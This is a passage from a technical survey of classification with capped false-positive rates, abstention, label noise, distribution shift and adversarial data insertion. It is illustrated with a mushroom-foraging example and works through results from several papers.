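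An unbiased estimate isn't good enough either, because it is too high about half the time. Yao and colleagues drew estimates of u and v from normal distributions centered on the true values, with a variance of 1 divided by the number of cases per class. The adjusted algorithm broke the cap in 19% to 21% of runs, about twice the permitted 10%. More data didn't help, because the estimation errors and the safety margin that would have to absorb them both shrink as one over the square root of the sample size. With an estimator that Liu and Tao published in 2016, the algorithm did far worse, breaking a 5% cap in 95% of runs in one setting with 2,000 cases per class.

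### Errors on dangerous cases that look safe

Labelers are most likely to record a dangerous case as safe when it looks safe. A classifier is also most likely to accept such cases, so leaving them out of the calibration sample makes the threshold too low.

Suppose labelers in the running example record half of the dangerous cases that score above 1 as safe and make no other mistakes. About 92% of dangerous cases keep the correct label, but few of these have high scores. The threshold that 5% of the correctly labeled dangerous cases exceed is about 1.33, which gives a true type I error of about 9%. If labelers miss 90% of the dangerous cases above 1, the threshold falls to 0.89 and the true type I error rises to 19%.

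The umbrella algorithm's safety margin doesn't help much. With half of the high-scoring dangerous cases missing, 1,000 calibration cases and α = δ = 0.05, the classifier exceeds the cap in about 98% of samples instead of at most 5%. Correcting for class-conditional noise would lower the threshold further. Yao and colleagues leave noise that depends on both the class and the features to future work.

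A limit on the worst noise rate still gives some protection if labelers never record safe cases as dangerous. If they record each kind of dangerous case as safe with probability at most ρ, at least a share 1 − ρ of the accepted dangerous cases keep their label, so the true type I error is at most α/(1 − ρ). For ρ = 1/2 and α = 5%, this bound is 10%, close to the 9% in the example. Massart noise, one of the standard models that Diochnos describes, requires the probability of a wrong label to stay below some fixed number less than 1/2 for every case. But it also allows mistakes on safe cases, and the true error can then exceed α/(1 − ρ). Suppose labelers label all 100 dangerous cases correctly but mislabel 200 of the 500 safe cases that the classifier rejects. A 5% cap lets the classifier accept 15 of the 300 cases recorded as dangerous. If all 15 are really dangerous, the true type I error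 is 15%.

An attacker who can choose which labels to change needs to change very few. Diochnos gives an example in which a hypothesis can label each group of cases independently of the others. If the attacker changes slightly more than half of the labels in each of the groups that together make up a share ε of the population, a learner that minimizes disagreements with the labels will be wrong on all of those groups. If one kind of dangerous case makes up 0.1% of the examples, changing about 0.05% of all labels can be enough to make the learner accept it.

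### What noisy labels reveal about the noise

If the hypothesis class contains the true rule and both noise rates are equal, a learner can estimate the noise from the recorded labels. The true rule disagrees only with the wrong labels, so if the best threshold in a large sample disagrees with 3% of labels, about 3% of them are wrong. Diochnos explains how to use a separate set of examples to get an upper limit on the noise in this way. But if the class doesn't contain the true rule, the learner will count its own errors as wrong labels.

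Without a hypothesis class, the data give only an upper limit on the noise. In the example with u = v = 0.15, nearly all of the highest-scoring cases are safe, but the density of cases labeled dangerous there is still about 17.6% (0.15/0.85) of the density of cases labeled safe. Those dangerous labels may all be errors, or every label may be correct and some dangerous cases may look exactly like the safest ones. The same ambiguity allowed only an upper limit on the share of safe cases in unlabeled data.

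The multiplier in the correction can therefore be anything from 0 to 0.214. At a threshold of 1.645, which accepts 13.8% of the recorded dangerous cases, the true type I error could be anywhere from 5% to 13.8%. This ambiguity is especially a problem here because the adjusted algorithm needs a lower limit on the noise, and we can never rule out zero noise from the recorded labels alone.

In *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, Scott, Blanchard and Handy resolve the ambiguity by assuming that neither class's distribution is a mixture that contains the other's. They prove that exactly one pair of true distributions then fits the data, and they call this solution maximal denoising because it attributes as much as possible to noise. In the example, it gives the correct multiplier of 0.214, but it is the most optimistic reading of the data for a user who must avoid false positives.

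Zhang, Tian and Li (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood*, instead assume that the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is a weighted sum of chosen features plus a constant. The running example fits this model, since its likelihood ratio is e^(2x − 2). Mixing some dangerous cases into the safe distribution would produce a ratio of a different shape, so this assumption makes it possible to distinguish noise from a real overlap between the classes. They prove that the recorded labels then determine the noise rates, provided that the features are linearly independent.

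Zhang and colleagues' method handles any number of classes and lets the user set a separate error cap for each. It treats the true labels as missing data. It repeatedly estimates each case's class probabilities from its features and recorded label, then refits the model using those probabilities as weights. The final estimates are used to find a classifier that meets the caps. Zhang and colleagues prove Neyman–Pearson oracle inequalities for the true labels, with two or more classes, and report near-oracle performance on simulated and real data. They describe these as the first such guarantees for more than two classes with noisy labels.

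The method needs no prior knowledge of the noise rates, but a wrong assumption about the shape of the score distributions can make it mistake dangerous cases for safe ones. Suppose every label is correct, but 5% of dangerous cases have scores from N(2,1), the same distribution as safe cases. The model fits these data perfectly by treating those dangerous cases as safe cases with wrong labels. For a 5% cap on type I error, it would set the threshold at 1.645, where the true error is 7.9%.

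### What an audit adds

Rechecking some labels can provide the lower limit on u that the correction needs. Suppose an expert rechecks 200 randomly chosen cases recorded as dangerous and finds that 30 are safe. With 95% confidence, u is then at least about 11%. With u set to 11% and v to zero, the adjusted algorithm would choose a threshold of about 2.04 if it had plenty of recorded data. It would reject 52% of safe cases, compared with 70% without the correction and 36% with perfect labels.

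But the audit also produced 170 confirmed dangerous cases, which the original umbrella algorithm can use as its calibration sample if the model wasn't trained on them. For α = δ = 0.05, the algorithm typically sets the threshold at about 2.02 and rejects 51% of safe cases. This is about as good as the correction, and it works even if the labelers' mistakes on safe cases aren't random, as long as the recorded dangerous cases are representative of all dangerous ones.

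Checking that requirement means looking for dangerous cases among those recorded as safe, which can take far more work. Suppose again that labelers record half of the dangerous cases scoring above 1 as safe, and that the threshold is 1.33. If the classes are equally common, about 6% of the accepted cases labeled "safe" are really dangerous, so an audit of 200 would find about 12. If only one case in 1,000 is dangerous, that share falls to about one in 16,000, and the same audit would almost certainly find none.

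## When deployment cases differ from training cases

Even perfectly labeled training cases may differ from deployment cases. The closure algorithm and agreement-based abstention still make no false positives, because their proofs hold for any distribution of new cases. The distribution affects only their coverage. For example, the earlier learner abstains on scores between 0.9 and 1.4, so if every deployment case falls in that gap, it makes no errors but has zero coverage.

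This guarantee requires correct labels and a true rule that still holds for the new cases. If a toxic Californian mushroom looks exactly like an edible one from the forager's home country, no rule based on appearance can label both correctly, and the guarantee fails. In the agnostic setting, the low-error strategy keeps matching the hypothesis that was best in training, but the cases that hypothesis gets wrong may be much more common in deployment.

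The next table shows what happens to the other guarantees in the running example, with the threshold at 1.645.

| Deployment population | Type I error | Dangerous cases accepted, per million cases |
|---|---|---|
| One case in 1,000 dangerous, as in training | 5% | 50 |
| One case in 10 dangerous | 5% | 5,000 |
| One in 1,000 dangerous, 5% of them scoring like safe cases | 7.9% | 79 |
| One in 1,000 dangerous, all of them scoring like safe cases | 64% | 639 |

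A cap on the type I error still holds if the share of dangerous cases changes, but it may not hold if a new kind of danger appears. A cap on the joint false positive rate may not hold after either change. For example, if a reliable learner accepts everything because dangerous cases were rare in training, its joint false positive rate rises to 10% when dangerous cases later make up 10% of the total.

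A user who can put an upper bound on s, the share of dangerous cases that are of new kinds, can allow for those cases in advance. In the worst case the classifier accepts all of them, so if its type I error on the old kinds is at most α, its overall type I error is at most (1 − s)α + s. To keep the overall error within 5% when s is 2%, the learner must cap the error on the old kinds at about 3.1%, which raises the type II error from 36% to 45%. If s may exceed 5%, only a threshold that rejects everything is sure to keep the error within 5%.

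### Abstaining on unfamiliar cases

A learner can do better if it sees unlabeled deployment cases and may abstain. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, call this setting PQ learning, after the training distribution P and the deployment distribution Q. The learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, keep its wrong predictions to at most a fraction ε of cases from Q and its abstentions to at most a fraction ε of cases from P. The definition assumes that one rule in the hypothesis class correctly labels cases from both distributions.

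The definition limits how often the learner abstains on the training distribution P because the deployment distribution Q may consist entirely of unfamiliar cases, on which the learner should abstain. The abstention rate on Q exceeds the rate on P by at most the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the largest difference in the probability that P and Q assign to any set of cases.

Abstention alone isn't enough, because an attacker who finds a single error can repeat it. Each copy looks normal by itself, so the suspicious number of copies can be detected only by examining the unlabeled deployment cases together. Goldwasser and colleagues tested this with handwritten letters, adding 3,000 nearly identical copies of one misclassified example of each letter. SelectiveNet, an abstaining neural network that ignores unlabeled deployment cases, had an error rate of about 77%. A simple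 method kept both errors and abstentions low by training a second classifier to tell training cases from deployment cases.

Their main algorithm, Rejectron, trains a classifier on the labeled data. It then looks for another hypothesis that also fits all the training data but disagrees with the classifier on as many deployment cases as possible, and abstains wherever the two disagree. It repeats this on the remaining cases until no such hypothesis disagrees with the classifier on more than a fraction ε of the deployment sample. The true rule is one of the candidates, so the classifier's errors on the cases it still labels make up at most that fraction of the sample. Rejectron never abstains on a training example, so it seldom abstains on new cases from P.

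Agreement-based abstention can abstain on every case when learning linear rules, even if training and deployment cases come from the same distribution. Rejectron works for every class of finite VC dimension d because it ignores disagreements that affect few deployment cases. But it permits some errors, and it needs on the order of d/ε² training examples and as many deployment examples, up to logarithmic factors, instead of the usual d/ε.

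Goldwasser and colleagues prove that some classes require this many. To see why, suppose a forager trains in a region with 100 rare kinds of mushroom, one of them toxic, and each kind makes up 0.01% of the mushrooms there. After 10,000 examples, the forager still hasn't seen about 37 of these kinds. In a new region, each of the 100 kinds makes up 1% of mushrooms. If the toxic kind is among those unseen, accepting the unseen kinds causes errors on 1% of mushrooms in the new region, compared with 0.01% at home. Abstaining on them avoids these errors but means abstaining on about 0.4% of mushrooms at home.

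The error rate in PQ learning is also a joint rate, so bounding it by ε gives no protection if the share of dangerous cases in deployment is below ε.

### How a reliable learner finds unfamiliar regions

Rejectron has to minimize mistakes over the whole class, which is often computationally hard. Kalai and Kanade replaced this step with reliable learning. Their algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, trains an ordinary classifier and then divides the cases into those it accepts and those it rejects.

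Among the accepted deployment cases, the learner has to find those that may be dangerous. It builds an artificial data set from equal numbers of training cases, with their true labels, and deployment cases, all labeled "dangerous". It then looks for a hypothesis that rejects as many of these deployment cases as possible but almost no safe training cases, and abstains on the cases that hypothesis rejects. It repeats the search on the remaining deployment cases until a new hypothesis rejects less than a fraction ε/2 of them.

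Here the hypothesis is a detector that flags unfamiliar cases, so a false positive is a familiar case that it flags. Many deployment cases look just like training cases, so no detector can separate the two groups completely. A learner that minimizes all mistakes might flag many familiar cases to catch more deployment cases. A reliable learner avoids these false positives by not flagging deployment cases that it can't tell apart from training cases.

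The true rule rejects every dangerous deployment case and no safe training case, and the reliable learner must do almost as well. So if more than a fraction ε of the remaining deployment cases are dangerous, the learner will find a hypothesis that rejects at least a fraction ε/2 of those remaining cases. When the search stops, at most a fraction ε of deployment cases are both dangerous and accepted.

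Each round removes at least a fraction ε/2 of the remaining deployment cases, so there are at most M = (2/ε)ln(1/ε) rounds. Each round may flag at most a fraction ε/M of training cases that are safe and accepted. The learner therefore abstains on at most a fraction ε of training cases, plus those the original classifier wrongly accepted. A symmetric procedure for rejected cases controls false negatives, but a user who cares only about false positives can skip it.

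Running both sides with ε/4 keeps the total error on Q and the abstention on P within ε. For ε = 10%, each side may take up to 295 rounds, and each call to the reliable learner must be accurate to within about 0.004%.

Slicing matters because a class may contain no hypothesis that separates all the familiar cases from all the unfamiliar ones. Suppose the rules are lines through the origin, the training cases are two opposite points u and −u, and deployment adds another opposite pair, v and −v. The labels of the first pair don't determine those of the second. Every line that puts v on one side puts −v on the other, so no line can separate one pair from the other. After slicing, the learner only has to separate v from u, or from −u, which a line can do.

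Kalai and Kanade also proved the converse, that a PQ learner can be used for reliable learning. The PQ learner receives the dangerous examples as its labeled training set and the safe examples as unlabeled deployment cases. The benchmark, which rejects every dangerous case, serves as the true rule. The final classifier rejects the cases that the PQ learner predicts to be dangerous and accepts the rest, including those on which it abstains. Accepting the abstentions lets through few dangerous cases, because the PQ learner abstains on few cases from P, which here is the distribution of dangerous cases. If neither class is too rare to sample, the proof limits the type I error itself to ε, which is stronger than the joint bound in the definition of reliable learning.

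### Computing time and imperfect hypotheses

Because of the equivalence, the computational results for reliable learning also apply to PQ learning, so conjunctions are probably hard for PQ learners too. Parity functions are easy to learn because the training labels determine the label of any case that is a sum of training cases (adding attributes modulo 2), and the learner can abstain on all others.

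In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved that deciding whether to refuse a whole deployment population is computationally equivalent to judging each case, if nothing is known about either distribution. A learner that refuses a population has distinguished it from the training population using a sample of cases. This yields a weak test for single cases, which they strengthen by dividing the cases into regions. Linear rules are therefore also hard to learn when the learner can only accept or refuse a whole population, unless it can ask for the labels of chosen cases before deployment.

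Knowing the training distribution also helps. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives a PQ learner for DNF formulas with s conjunctions when all combinations of the n attributes are equally likely in training. For fixed error and abstention rates, it runs in time n^O(log² s). The exponent in the best earlier method grew roughly as √s.

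When no hypothesis fits the data perfectly, the bounds become loose. If the best hypothesis errs on 1% of cases in each population, Goldwasser and colleagues show that no learner can always keep both its error rate and its abstention rate below about 3.5%. In this situation, Chandrasekaran and colleagues' bound allows an error rate of about 21% when abstention is capped at 10%.

Users can also assign a loss to each abstention. In *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021), the bound on the expected total loss rises by the loss per abstention times the total variation distance between P and Q. If an abstention counts as a tenth of an error and the distance is 30%, the bound rises by 0.03 errors per case.

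### Borrowing data from another population

Sometimes a learner has a few labeled cases from the population it will serve (the target) and many from another (the source). *Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift* (Kalan, Neugut and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that allows the distributions of both classes to differ between source and target. Earlier methods of this kind required the dangerous cases to have the same distribution in both populations.

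Applying the target's cap to the source can set the threshold too low or too high. In the running example, suppose the source's dangerous cases score one point lower than the target's, following N(−1,1). A 5% cap on the source gives a threshold of 0.645, and the classifier accepts 26% of the target's dangerous cases. If the source's dangerous cases score one point higher instead, the threshold is 2.645, and the classifier rejects 74% of the target's safe cases.

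The method therefore lets the target data choose the source's cap:

1. It keeps the hypotheses that meet the target's cap on the target sample, up to a slack, and have nearly the lowest observed type II loss there.
2. It finds the lowest source cap, no stricter than α, that at least one of these hypotheses meets on the source sample, again up to a slack. It drops the hypotheses that don't meet this cap.
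3. Among the rest, it looks for one that is nearly the best on safe cases from both populations. If there is none, it picks the best on safe target cases.

In the example where the source's dangerous cases score higher than the target's, the second step favors the highest remaining thresholds, which reduces the target's type I error. In the example where they score lower, the second step changes nothing because the candidates already meet the source's cap.

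Misleading source data can do only limited harm, because the learner uses them only to choose among hypotheses that the target data already support. With probability at least 1 − 4δ, the target's type I loss is at most α + 2ε₀, where ε₀ shrinks as one over the square root of the number of dangerous target examples. The excess type II loss is at most a constant times the margin for target data alone, and both bounds improve if the source is informative.

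The theorem assumes a convex surrogate loss, a convex hypothesis class of limited complexity, and at least as many dangerous as safe target examples. It also requires that some hypothesis have a type I loss of at most α/8 on the target, and that ε₀ be at most 7α/16. For a 10% cap, the hinge loss and δ = 0.05, meeting the condition on ε₀ alone requires more than 60,000 dangerous target examples.

Kalan and colleagues tested the method with far less data. They used records from one location (the source) to help detect heavy rain at another (the target), with 40 target cases of each class and a 10% cap on type I error. With an informative source, the method's type I error stayed close to the cap, while a classifier trained only on target data exceeded it by more and had a higher type II error. With an uninformative source, the method did about as well as the target-only classifier.

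For a strict cap, 40 dangerous target cases are enough to use the umbrella algorithm instead, since it needs only 29 for α = 10% and δ = 5%. The model that provides the scores can be trained entirely on source data. A poor source would then raise only the type II error.

### Cases that someone inserts

An attacker may also add correctly labeled cases to the data. These can only enlarge the closure, which remains free of dangerous cases, but they can push the true error rate above a calibrated cap. If the attacker adds 1,000 obviously dangerous, low-scoring cases to a calibration sample of 1,000, the umbrella algorithm with α = δ = 0.05 lowers its threshold, which typically raises the true type I error to about 8.3%.

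*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner that receives cases one at a time. Each case is either a random draw from a fixed distribution or one that an attacker inserted, and the learner never finds out which. For each case, the learner predicts or abstains, then sees the correct label. Every wrong prediction counts against it, but abstentions count only on randomly drawn cases.

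An attacker could force a learner that cannot abstain to make endless mistakes, even on threshold rules, by always choosing a score between the highest known dangerous score and the lowest known safe one. With agreement-based abstention, the learner makes no mistakes on threshold rules. On average, it abstains on fewer than 30 in a million genuine cases, because the cases an attacker inserts can only narrow the gap between those two scores. For classes of rules where this strategy would abstain too often, the learner has to risk some mistakes.

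*Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) shows that a learner can make few mistakes if it knows the distribution of genuine cases. The learner measures its remaining uncertainty by the probability that the version space can label a small random set of genuine cases in every possible way. If both labels for a new case would leave much uncertainty, the learner abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label that would leave more, so every mistake reduces the uncertainty by a constant factor. For linear rules in the plane and a million cases, the learner abstains on at most two genuine cases on average and makes at most 144 mistakes, all of which could be false positives.

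A learner does much worse when it doesn't know the distribution. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) proves that for some classes of VC dimension 1, the total number of mistakes and counted abstentions must grow at least as √T over T cases. The proof divides the sequence into about √T blocks that look equally plausible, only one of which is genuine. Whether the learner predicts or abstains, each case then adds on the order of 1/√T to the expected total.

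Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, gave the first method that works for every class of finite VC dimension when the attacker fixes the inserted cases in advance. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues then showed that the best possible trade-off over T cases is on the order of Tᵃ mistakes and dT^(1−a) abstentions, for any a from 0 up to 1. With a million cases and d = 1, ignoring constants, the learner can choose 1,000 of each, for example, or about 32 mistakes and 32,000 abstentions. Essentially the same bounds hold if the learner never sees the labels of cases on which it abstains, as when a forager throws away doubtful mushrooms.

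Random label noise makes the problem harder because a single label can no longer rule out a hypothesis. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) solves the problem for threshold rules when the learner knows the distribution of genuine cases and labels are wrong at the same rate in both directions. The learner abstains wherever the remaining thresholds disagree, and divides that region into three parts that are equally likely to contain a genuine case. Once enough cases have fallen in the middle part, the learner drops any threshold that mismatches clearly more of the labels there than the best threshold does.

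This works even if the attacker inserted every case in the middle part. At least half of those cases lie on one side of the true threshold, and any threshold in the outer part on that side misclassifies all of them. Each update therefore removes about a third of the region with high probability. With a million cases and 10% label noise, the bound is about 28,000 expected abstentions on genuine cases, and at 40% noise it is about 230,000.

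The expected number of mistakes, beyond those due to noise, is at most one. But this is an average. The learner has a chance of at most 1/T of dropping the true threshold, and if it does, it could err on all T cases.
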